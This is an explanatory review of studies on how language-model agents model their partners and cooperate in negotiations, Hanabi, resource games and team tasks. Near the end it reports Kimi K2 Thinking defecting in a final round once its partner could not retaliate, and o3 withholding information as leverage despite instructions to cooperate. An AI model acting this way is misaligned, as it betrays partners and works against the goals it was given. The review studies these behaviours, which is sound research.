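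One party was a saboteur that secretly wanted the talks to fail but posed as an ordinary negotiator with demanding standards. Between seven and ten of the possible deals satisfied all four honest parties. A deal could pass with at most one rejection, so the honest parties could pass one over the saboteur's objection only if they all agreed.

The researchers told some honest parties to be pragmatic and others to be hard bargainers, who should normally reject a deal that barely beat their threshold. One version of the experiment had two hard bargainers and the other had one, but their payoffs also differed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hard bargainer.

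The same five parties played 20 games in a row. They couldn't see transcripts of earlier games, but each honest party could carry forward a private trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party, starting at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating the scores after each game.

| Method | What the language model does | How the score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | Counts good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment | A program combines the counts with older evidence, which loses a tenth of its weight each game |
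| Rubric | Rates each party on five measures, such as how often its vote sank a deal | 70% old score, 30% new rating |
| Free-form | Rates each party by criteria it chooses itself | 70% old score, 30% new rating |

In the beta method, the program first scales each game's counts so that they add up to 1. Three good acts and one bad one become 0.75 and 0.25. It then adds 1 to each side, as if it had already seen one good and one bad game, and calculates the good share:

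(0.75 + 1) / (0.75 + 0.25 + 2) = 0.58.

If the next game contains only good acts, the score rises to 0.69.

In games with two hard bargainers, agents based on two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, usually found the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and scoring method. Gemini did best with free-form scoring, ranking the saboteur last about 98% of the time over all 20 games, followed by the beta method and then the rubric. The order was reversed for Grok.

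### Scores, advice and controls

The researchers gave some agents only the scores and a definition of trust, and gave others advice on using the scores as well. They told voters in the second group that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was "likely near the best you can get", and told proposers to write off the vote of a party whose votes never matched its words. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement. Wherever the scores were real, they were free-form scores.

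| What the honest agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Scores only | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Scores and advice | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Advice, with random scores | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Advice, with replayed scores | 50.0 | 61.5 | Not run | Not run |

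Scores alone didn't significantly raise either model's agreement rate with any of the three methods. With advice, Grok's rate rose by up to 23 percentage points over its rate with no scores.

The fixed scores test whether the advice works without any information about the partners. It didn't, and in three of the four columns agreement was lower than with no scores. The random scores test whether agents just need a reason to treat some partners differently from others. With random scores and one hard bargainer, Grok's agreement rate rose by 10 points, though chance could explain the rise. Real scores added another 13 points, which chance is unlikely to explain. So the information mattered, but it may not account for the whole 23-point rise.

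To rule out the possibility that advice helped by improving the scores themselves, the researchers took scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and replayed them to Grok agents that had it. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 points for free-form scores, 28 for the rubric and 30.5 for the beta method. The agents had the same information as before, so the advice must have changed how they used it.

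The 30.5-point rise is partly a recovery. Agents with beta scores and no advice had agreed in only 35.5% of games, 10 points below the rate for agents with no scores. Replaying scores with two hard bargainers raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The honest parties gained as a group and the saboteur lost. With free-form scores and advice, the amount Grok's honest parties earned above their thresholds rose by 28% when there were two hard bargainers and by 45% when there was one, counting failed talks as zero. The increase came from reaching more deals, since the average value of a deal hardly changed. Sarker and colleagues don't report how the four honest parties shared the gain.

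### Why Gemini gained less

With two hard bargainers, Gemini's agreement rate was 47% whether it had no scores, free-form scores, or free-form scores and advice. Around 90% of its failed games with scores were near misses, in which a deal that suited all four honest parties failed because one hard bargainer voted against it with the saboteur. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur. But across both models, such hard bargainers recognised in only 0.8% of cases that their vote was decisive.

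Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or set aside their trust scores in 74% to 94% of these votes, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok's. One Gemini agent wrote that its high trust in the proposer "does not mean that I need to accept this proposal".

The agent's reasoning made sense given its instructions, which were to settle for a merely acceptable deal only on strong evidence that the other parties had nothing more to give. A reliable partner may still have more to give. The advice was to treat an offer backed by trusted parties as close to the best available. Grok may therefore have gained because the advice resolved a conflict in its instructions, rather than because Grok got better at reasoning about votes.

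A single trust score also mixes up how predictable a partner is with whether it wants a deal. When Grok's agents used free-form scoring with advice, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the pragmatic parties gave it 0.31. The saboteur was predictable because it always voted no, and the hard bargainers often interpreted this as a sign of reliability. An agent deciding whom to work with needs to know whether its partner wants a deal.

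### Simulating the partner's replies

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, gave an agent a way to test its offers before making them. They first had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the same kind of sale 20 times. They included each agent's past results in its prompt and told it to learn from them, but its average reward in the last five sales was usually about the same as in the first five.

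Their method adds four steps to each of the agent's turns:

1. The agent lists several strategies, normally five, and writes an offer based on each.
2. Another language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the partner's habits and plays the partner's role.
3. For each offer, the agent's model and the simulated partner play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent makes the offer that earned it the most in simulation.

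Suppose a buyer can pay up to $63 and is considering offers of $48, $51 and $54. In simulation, the seller walks away from $48, counters $51 with $52, which the buyer accepts, and accepts $54. The three offers earn the buyer 0, 11 and 9 points, so it offers $51. The trade plans that failed to help in the car sales did not include this kind of simulation.

The idea comes from fictitious play, a learning rule in game theory in which a player assumes that its partner will act as it has on average in the past and chooses the best response. The simulator does this with language instead of counting moves. When it doesn't know how the partner would react, it is prompted to assume the best outcome for the agent. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from the replies, which suits a series of small negotiations better than a single important one.

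Liu and colleagues compared the simulator with several other ways of using more computation. The table shows how much three of them changed an agent's reward compared with the same model negotiating normally, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the partner. The researchers don't state the units.

| How the agent chose an offer | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer / seller | Qwen3, buyer / seller | Llama 3.3, buyer / seller |
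|---|---|---|---|
| A model judged several candidates without simulating replies | +0.7 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +18.1 | −1.8 / +10.6 |
| Simulation, without separate strategies | −1.2 / +2.8 | +1.6 / +11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
| Simulation, with one offer per strategy | +3.0 / +2.8 | +10.0 / +18.5 | +4.8 / +14.7 |

The full method also did best in five of six tests of a second game, in which agents traded resources. But simulation accounts for only part of the gain. Qwen3 sellers did almost as well when a model judged the candidate offers without simulation. Much of the benefit disappeared when the agent sampled its offers without first listing different strategies, probably because even an accurate simulator is little help when the offers are all similar.

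Longer reasoning was a poor substitute for simulation. Qwen3 buyers did slightly worse with built-in reasoning turned on, and gained only 2.6 when they imagined all the negotiations in a single response. In a separate test with Gemini, simulating four candidates used about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as negotiating normally. Simulating ten candidates instead of four brought almost no further gain.

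The simulator also did better in direct competition with an agent that predicted its partner's private cost or budget and wrote the prediction into its prompt. This is the closest test of simulation against a stored estimate.

A partner model's predictions don't have to be perfect. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in an offer's simulated value is at most the sum of the errors at each of the partner's remaining turns. If the simulated partner's probabilities are off by no more than 5 percentage points at each of five turns, the estimated value is off by at most 25% of the maximum reward. The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice as large, because the agent may overrate one plan and underrate another. The paper's formula for this loss omits the factor of two.

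Who benefits from the simulator depends on the game. In the sale, the seller's cost was $43 and the buyer's limit was $63, so any deal between those prices split the same $20. The simulator could help its user only by preventing failed deals or by getting the user a larger share at the partner's expense.

In the resource game, each agent started with 25 units of a resource that it valued at 0.5 each and 5 units of another that it valued at 2.5 each. Its partner had the opposite amounts and values. If each gives the other its 25 units, both gain 50 points. If one agent gets the partner's 25 units for only 5 of its own, it gains 60 and the partner gains nothing. A good simulator could help an agent find either deal. The combined value was highest when both agents used the method, so the method seems to have helped them find better trades as well as claim more for themselves.

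### Prompts about what the partner wants

Asking an agent to think about its partner takes much less computation than simulating the partner. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach in the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Here, the proposer could make up to five offers, and both players got nothing if the responder rejected them all.

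The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. They either asked neither player to reason or asked both to reason in the same way: step by step, about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, about the other player's, or about both. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers conclude that theory-of-mind prompts brought the models closer to human norms, such as a greedy proposer keeping at least 70% of the money, but the evidence is weak. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, theory-of-mind prompts brought opening offers 16 cents closer to the norm, but asking for no reasoning at all brought them 14 cents closer. When the researchers reran the analysis to allow for similarities between repeated games with the same setup, seven of the eight significant effects of reasoning method were no longer significant. The effect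 of theory-of-mind prompts on opening offers remained significant, but with weaker support.

A player closer to the norm also doesn't necessarily earn more. A greedy proposer can move closer to the norm by taking more from its partner, and a selfless one by giving more away.

A revised version from October 2026 includes a table of payoffs for four newer models. In each condition, a greedy proposer played ten games with a selfless responder. The theory-of-mind prompt asked both players to think about themselves and each other.

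| Model | No reasoning prompt: proposer / responder | Theory-of-mind prompt: proposer / responder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $8.50 / $1.50 | $5.50 / $4.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | $8.00 / $2.00 | $5.80 / $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $9.00 / $1.00 | $8.90 / $1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $6.00 / $3.00 | $7.80 / $2.20 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, the prompt moved more than $2 a game from the proposer to the responder. Gemini's proposers still opened with greedy offers, but the games lasted 3.7 rounds on average instead of 1.4, so the responders must have rejected more offers. The rejections made the outcome more equal, although the responders were supposed to be selfless. The prompt had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.8 and helped GPT-5.4 nano's proposers.

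When both of Gemini's players were selfless, the prompt helped both. They agreed in all ten games with it, but in only five of ten without it. Since both players received the prompt, these games can't show what an agent gains when it alone thinks about its partner.

### Training an agent to adapt

The trust scores and the simulator both work with unmodified models. Sarker and colleagues suggest training agents to make better use of trust. Liu and colleagues argue that training has a basic limit, because no single policy is best against every partner.

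The proof uses a partner that accepts a reasonable offer only if it comes with one particular message, and otherwise ends the talks. For any fixed policy, the proof makes this the message that the policy is least likely to send. The policy then almost always fails, although an agent that knew the right message would succeed every time.

The proof is correct but has little relevance to ordinary partners, who don't insist on secret phrases. It also covers only a single negotiation. Training could still produce an agent that reads the record of earlier negotiations and adapts its approach to each partner. Its policy would be fixed only in the sense that its weights stay the same.

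Whether training produces that kind of agent depends on the partners it trains with. If each partner repeats a single move, an agent has a reason to learn to tell partners apart in a stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

The training results described earlier don't show that the agents adapted to individual partners. Mistral 7B may have learned to cooperate with anyone, and In2AI's agent could have learned to give clues that suit most Codenames teammates without learning anything about its own teammate.

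### When a partner model does harm

The clearest harm in these studies came from scores that ranked the partners correctly. Sarker and colleagues also ran their negotiations with two hard bargainers on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning turned off. The table gives the results with advice. The gap is the difference between the honest parties' average score and the saboteur's score. The last column gives the honest parties' average points above their thresholds.

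| Scoring method | Saboteur ranked last | Gap in scores | Games with agreement | Honest parties' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores or advice | – | – | 66.5% | 7.17 |
| Rubric | 93.5% | 0.13 | 41.0% | 3.75 |
| Beta reputation | 81.9% | 0.31 | 57.5% | 5.19 |
| Free-form | 97.1% | 0.75 | 76.0% | 7.92 |

Rubric scores cut the honest parties' gain by almost half, even though they nearly always ranked the saboteur last. This is probably because the rubric's scores fell in a narrow range. If honest partners score only slightly higher than the saboteur, an agent advised to doubt low-scoring parties may doubt everyone. In the controls with reasoning turned on, giving every partner a score of 0.5 usually lowered agreement too, which fits this explanation. But the scoring methods also differ in other ways, so a proper test would spread the rubric's scores further apart without changing their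 order.

A partner model can therefore rank every partner correctly and still lead an agent to the wrong vote. The simulator avoids this problem by predicting what each offer will earn, so there is no score to translate into a decision. But it needs a record of past dealings, a varied set of offers and much more computation than trust scores do. Trust scores helped most when they clearly separated the partners and came with advice the agent followed.

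Both kinds of partner model rely on the partner's past behavior, which is risky when the partner is changing too. In Mu and colleagues' coordination game, two agents that each kept adjusting to the other's apparent depth of reasoning never scored a point. The simulator still did well against partners that learned from earlier negotiations, perhaps because their habits changed slowly enough for its summary to stay useful.

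## What do theory-of-mind test scores predict about cooperation?

Giving an agent a model of each partner takes work, so a developer might prefer to start with a language model that already understands other agents well. Theory-of-mind tests may be an easy way to find one, but only if models that score well on them also cooperate well. Few studies have checked this directly.

### False-belief stories

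Psychologists call stories like the one about Maxi false-belief tests. In a paper published in 2024, Michal Kosinski tested 11 language models on 40 newly written false-belief tasks. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model passed a task only if it got all eight right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while the oldest models passed none.

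In the same year, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with about 1,900 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone without realising it. But it did well when the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, so it had apparently made the right inference in the original test but didn't commit to it.

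Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had already shown in 2023 that a small change to a test story could make a model fail. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, although she could now see the popcorn. He argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average. That is reasonable for judging whether a model understands minds at all, but to predict how well it will cooperate, we need to know how often it fails in the situations it will meet.

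### One problem in two settings

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) changed the whole setting of a problem but kept its logic. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In one setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt tells the model what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and the model predicts which container he will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks it holds a fruit he likes and the box doesn't. That is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time.

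In the other setting, someone at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The genres are action, romance or both, so every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films.

In both settings, a human-like model that combined beliefs, desires and costs fitted GPT-4o's predictions better than any simpler model did. But its predictions in one setting correlated at only 0.48 with its predictions for the matching situations in the other. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from an action, its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 across settings, but its inferences about desires correlated at only 0.18.

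Muchovej and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's inferences with its own predictions. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes apples would walk there. It didn't do this reliably in either setting. They conclude that GPT-4o has no consistent causal model of how mental states produce behaviour.

The mismatch between settings is weaker evidence than the inconsistency within a single setting. Waiting another 85 minutes for a film is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a sensible predictor might give different answers for the two. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave the same way, but they tested only this one, which was two and a half years old by December 2026.

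They didn't measure cooperation either, but their results give a reason to doubt that a test score will carry over. A model that predicts people well when the problem is about fruit may do so less well when the problem is about something else.

### What a predictive test needs

*Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026) reports that many researchers object to theory-of-mind tests because they rely on static, artificial stories seen from the outside. Riemer and colleagues' experiments lend some support to this objection, since several models predicted their partners' moves and still played badly. An artificial test can still be a useful predictor, but whether these tests predict cooperation has to be checked against data.

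The theory-of-mind scores and the cooperation outcomes have to come from different tasks. Otherwise, anything that helps a model with the shared task, such as knowing the rules well, will raise both.

The comparison also needs many models, because each model counts as one data point no matter how many games it plays. With 14 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance.

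Finally, researchers have to account for general ability. If general ability correlates at 0.8 with both a theory-of-mind score and success in a cooperative game, the score and success will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if understanding other minds contributes nothing of its own.

### Hints in Hanabi

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of theory-of-mind scores with success in a game. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Each of 14 models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, played 30 to 50 five-player games.

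Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down why it chose that hint and how it expected the other player to interpret it. The receiver wrote down what it thought the hint meant. After the game, a language model compared these statements and produced two scores. The first-order score is high when the receiver's interpretation matches the giver's reason. The second-order score is high when the giver correctly predicted the interpretation.

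Across the 14 models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more for collaboration than predicting how the partner will interpret you, and recommend that developers concentrate on the first skill.

The difference between the two correlations is too uncertain to support that advice. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 0.9 for the first-order score and about 0.1 to 0.85 for the second-order score.

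The scores also don't isolate the skills they are named after. A clear hint is easier to interpret, so the first-order score depends on the giver as well as the receiver. Both scores come from the same games as the outcome, and a team that communicates well will do better on all three. The grading model may also give higher marks to players that explain themselves well, regardless of what they understood.

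Some pairs of models had nearly the same theory-of-mind scores but very different results. The figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | First-order score | Second-order score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 65.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.5 | 53.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini both averaged about 76 across the two theory-of-mind scores, but GPT-4.1 mini's game score was more than three times as high. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B were almost identical on both theory-of-mind scores, but Qwen3's game score was nearly five times as high. The best player, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 30 in the game.

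The models fell into two groups, with average game scores either at most 7.2 or at least 19.6, and much of the overall correlation reflects the difference between these groups. Among the eight stronger models, the correlation between game score and first-order score was about 0.60, but it falls to about 0.25 when Qwen3 30B is excluded. The correlation was about 0.79 among the six weaker models, though their game scores differed by less than four points.

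General ability could explain why the models fell into two groups. All five models that Liang and colleagues classed as reasoning models were in the stronger group, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Hanabi players have to remember earlier hints, work out which cards are still missing and avoid illegal moves, and the researchers didn't separate these skills from understanding the other players.

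Hanabi is also fully cooperative, so players have no reason to give misleading hints or to doubt that a hint is honest, as they might in a mixed-motive game.

### Tests that resemble the game

ToM-SSI, which Bortoletto and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a theory-of-mind test that includes conflict between agents. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes it as a test in which up to four agents move around and communicate, some may obstruct others, and the model must track what several of them think at once. This is much closer to a mixed-motive game than a false-belief story about an object in a cupboard is. But greater realism doesn't establish that the scores predict cooperation, which would require running the same models in a separate game and comparing the results.

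An older study, GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), made a comparison of this kind. It simulates five agents who share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. When the lake is full, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without reducing the stock. To choose a sustainable catch, an agent has to predict what the others will take. If the other four take 15 tons each, the stock will shrink even if the agent takes nothing.

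Separate questions also tested these skills. Some were about the rules, and others were about how much an agent could safely take. In one set, the model had to form its own belief about how much the other agents would take. Models that answered better generally kept the resource going longer.

Asking the questions outside the simulation was better than scoring statements made during play. But the questions covered the same resource and rules as the simulation, and arithmetic and planning helped with both. So GovSim is stronger evidence that models need to understand a particular dilemma to manage it than that a general ability to predict others leads to cooperation.

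### From economic games to teamwork

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) comes closest to meeting all the requirements, although its predictor is behaviour in games instead of a theory-of-mind score. It covers 41 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Each model first played six economic games, by default as ten players in two groups of five.

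Teams of agents based on the same models then analysed data sets and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. GPT-5.4 mini graded each report from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers ran 17,388 of these simulations. They controlled for model size, whether the model was a reasoning model, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. As in the stag hunt, high effort is worthwhile only if the others also choose it. In the common-pool game, ten players take tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever is left is tripled and shared equally. A player gains 0.7 tokens by taking one more, but the other nine lose a total of 2.7. A second version lets players pay to punish members of their own group who take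 too much.

The table shows how much a report's score changed when a model was one standard deviation higher on a measure and everything else stayed the same.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| More taken, with punishment possible | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
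| More given to one's own group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| More drawn from the pool, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in the games robustly predicts how its teams perform, but most of the effects change sign from one outcome to another. Cooperative behaviour often predicts worse reports. For example, models that gave more to their group in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports.

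The two common-pool figures for quality are implausibly large. Taking one standard deviation more in one game supposedly raises quality by 65% of the scale, while the same increase in a nearly identical game lowers it by 52%. Estimates like these tend to appear when two predictors are almost duplicates, because the analysis can then fit a large positive effect and a large negative one that mostly cancel out. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would gain only 13% of the scale.

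The O-ring game is the only one that points the same way for all three outcomes, but it is hard to say what it measures. Workers draw units from a shared pool of 200 to do their jobs, and each unit costs them a point. A worker who draws w units works at quality w/10. A team's output is

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (the product of its five members' qualities),

and every worker earns 20 points if both teams produce at least 50. If all ten workers draw 5 units, each team produces about 23, so they fail and lose 5 points each. If they all draw 6, each team produces about 54 and every worker ends up with 14 points. If they all draw 10, they succeed but keep only 10 points each.

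Drawing more helps the group up to 6 units and wastes resources beyond that. Kumar and colleagues describe the models that drew the most as both using up shared resources and withdrawing from joint work, but a worker that withdrew from joint work would draw nothing.

The estimates are also probably less certain than they look. The 3,473 data points come from only 41 models, about 85 for each. If a model writes poor reports for a reason specific to that model, all 85 of its data points will reflect it. The published formula has no term for such differences between models, so it counts those data points as independent evidence. The main comparison is effectively between 41 models, using 11 facts about each. A tougher test would fit the formula to some of the models and check how well it predicts the others.

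Prompting models to consider what others were thinking moved their play in the study's economic games slightly closer to the outcome that was best for everyone, by 3.5% of the distance from purely selfish play to that outcome. In the science teams, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may reason well about others when that is the whole task and less well when they also have a data set to analyse. They cite EnactToM, a 2026 benchmark in which many models answered questions about others' beliefs well but failed to use that understanding when acting in a simulated environment.

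The science teams shared a goal, so even a reliable result would not show how these models treat partners whose interests conflict with theirs. The games could still help developers screen many models quickly if the predictions held up, since a round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run.

### Unfamiliar partners

If test scores are poor predictors, researchers can instead measure cooperation itself, with partners the agent has never met. The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, did this in text-based social simulations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In one scenario, friends who prefer different pubs try to end up at the same one, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed. In another, workers decide whether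 to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents developed on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on 14 new ones. Each agent played in two kinds of group. In the first, most of the players were copies of the agent, which tests whether it can sustain cooperation with its copies. In the second, it joined a majority that already had its own way of behaving. The second kind is the better test of adaptation, because an agent can do well among its copies by following a habit they all share.

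The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple agent designed to act rationally. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing them to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

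Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so differences in general model ability can't explain the ranking. The contest therefore compared the code around the model and didn't show which models cooperate best. The low scores may partly reflect Gemma 2's weakness, since it sometimes produced meaningless output.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents had overfit to the public scenarios. Interactive scores can therefore also fail to carry over, even between scenarios of the same general type, so they need the same checks as written-test scores.

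*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and a wider range of games. It tested 11 models, most of them from late 2025, and 50 people in 24 mixed-motive games. Each model played against a fixed pool of opponents, with and without messages. The study scored each model's behaviour, stated reasoning and messages separately. The reasoning score included how well the model considered its opponents' beliefs and likely actions, so it partly measures stated theory of mind.

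The table gives average scores out of 100 in the hardest games, which involve hidden information.

| Player | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The DeepSeek model had the highest reasoning score, but its behaviour score was below the human average and its message score was the lowest. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate" and found it in all three models they classed as reasoning-oriented.

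For seven of the other eight models, the reasoning and behaviour scores in these games are within a point of each other. This isn't good evidence that reasoning predicts behaviour, because the judge that scored the reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, also had access to the agent's actions and may have rated reasoning higher when the moves succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the models tested, although Xie and colleagues report that a different judge gave the same main findings.

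The behaviour score evidently rewards cooperation as well as points earned. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where a player always earns more points by defecting, a program that always defected scored 61, while GPT-5.1 scored 97. A high score may therefore reflect a tendency to cooperate as much as an accurate view of the partner.

An agent's past behavior can also be a poor guide to its next move, even with the same partner. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds, then defected in the last, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate. The judge's rating of self-interest in Kimi's reasoning rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. A test that scored only moves and stopped after round nine would have given Kimi a nearly perfect score for cooperation.

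## How can a failure to understand a partner be told from unwillingness to cooperate?

Kimi K2 Thinking defected in the only round when GPT-5.1 couldn't retaliate, and its written reasoning had become more self-interested by then, so its motive is fairly clear. Most defections are harder to explain, because the agent may have misjudged its partner, or judged it correctly and not cared. Better information about the partner would help the agent cooperate in the first case, but could help it exploit the partner in the second.

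### Five causes of the same defection

Whether a defection is a mistake depends on the game. With the payoffs given earlier and a 0.6 chance of each further round, an agent trying to maximize its points should cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. If the chance of another round is only 0.3, always defecting earns 12.1 points on average and always cooperating earns 11.4, so defecting is correct.

The table lists five possible causes of a defection, each with a change that should lead the agent to cooperate.

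| Why the agent defected | What to change |
|---|---|
| It misread the rules or payoffs | Restate them, and check that it can say what each outcome earns |
| It has a wrong belief about its partner | Tell it truthfully how the partner will respond to each move |
| Its belief is right, but it works out its own move badly | Tell it what each plan would earn |
| It correctly worked out that defecting pays | Remove the cost of cooperating |
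| It gives no weight to its partner's points | Tell it to maximize the players' combined points |

Researchers can work down the table, making one change at a time and keeping the earlier ones in place. The first change that produces cooperation points to the cause, because it should have no effect on an agent whose problem is further down. For example, GPT-5.4 chose much better in hide-and-seek once it was told what its opponent believed, so it had mainly lacked the right belief. Llama 3 70B played badly even when its prompt stated its partner's next move, so its main problem was working out a response.

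Extra text in a prompt can also change an agent's choice for other reasons. An agent told that its partner will return cooperation may take this as a hint that it should cooperate. One way to check is to give some agents a message of the same form but with no useful information, as Sarker and colleagues did with random trust scores.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds as employees of an imaginary company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could ask for information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they liked.

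Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy, but only the agent that submitted a task earned money for it. The researchers prompted every agent to cooperate and maximize the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, sending whatever others requested and submitting tasks immediately. The researchers treat that total as optimal.

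To separate competence from willingness, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In the first version, the system made all the necessary requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the second, the system granted every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks. The researchers interpret a low score in the first version as a failure to cooperate and a low score in the second as a lack of competence. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the optimum.

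| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was poor at making them or at submitting its work. o3 had the opposite pattern, and its private reasoning suggests it was holding information back. About 39% of its notes contained language about withholding or leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

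The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is much weaker. It answered about 95% of requests when nothing was automated, and only 0.1% of its notes used such language. Automating the requests cut its output by two-thirds, which shouldn't happen to an agent whose only fault is unwillingness to share. It also left about 40% of its ready tasks unsubmitted, which reduced its own earnings as well as the group's. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. However, the submission figures are uncertain because the paper gives o3-mini's rate in the ordinary condition as 95% in one place and 51% in another.

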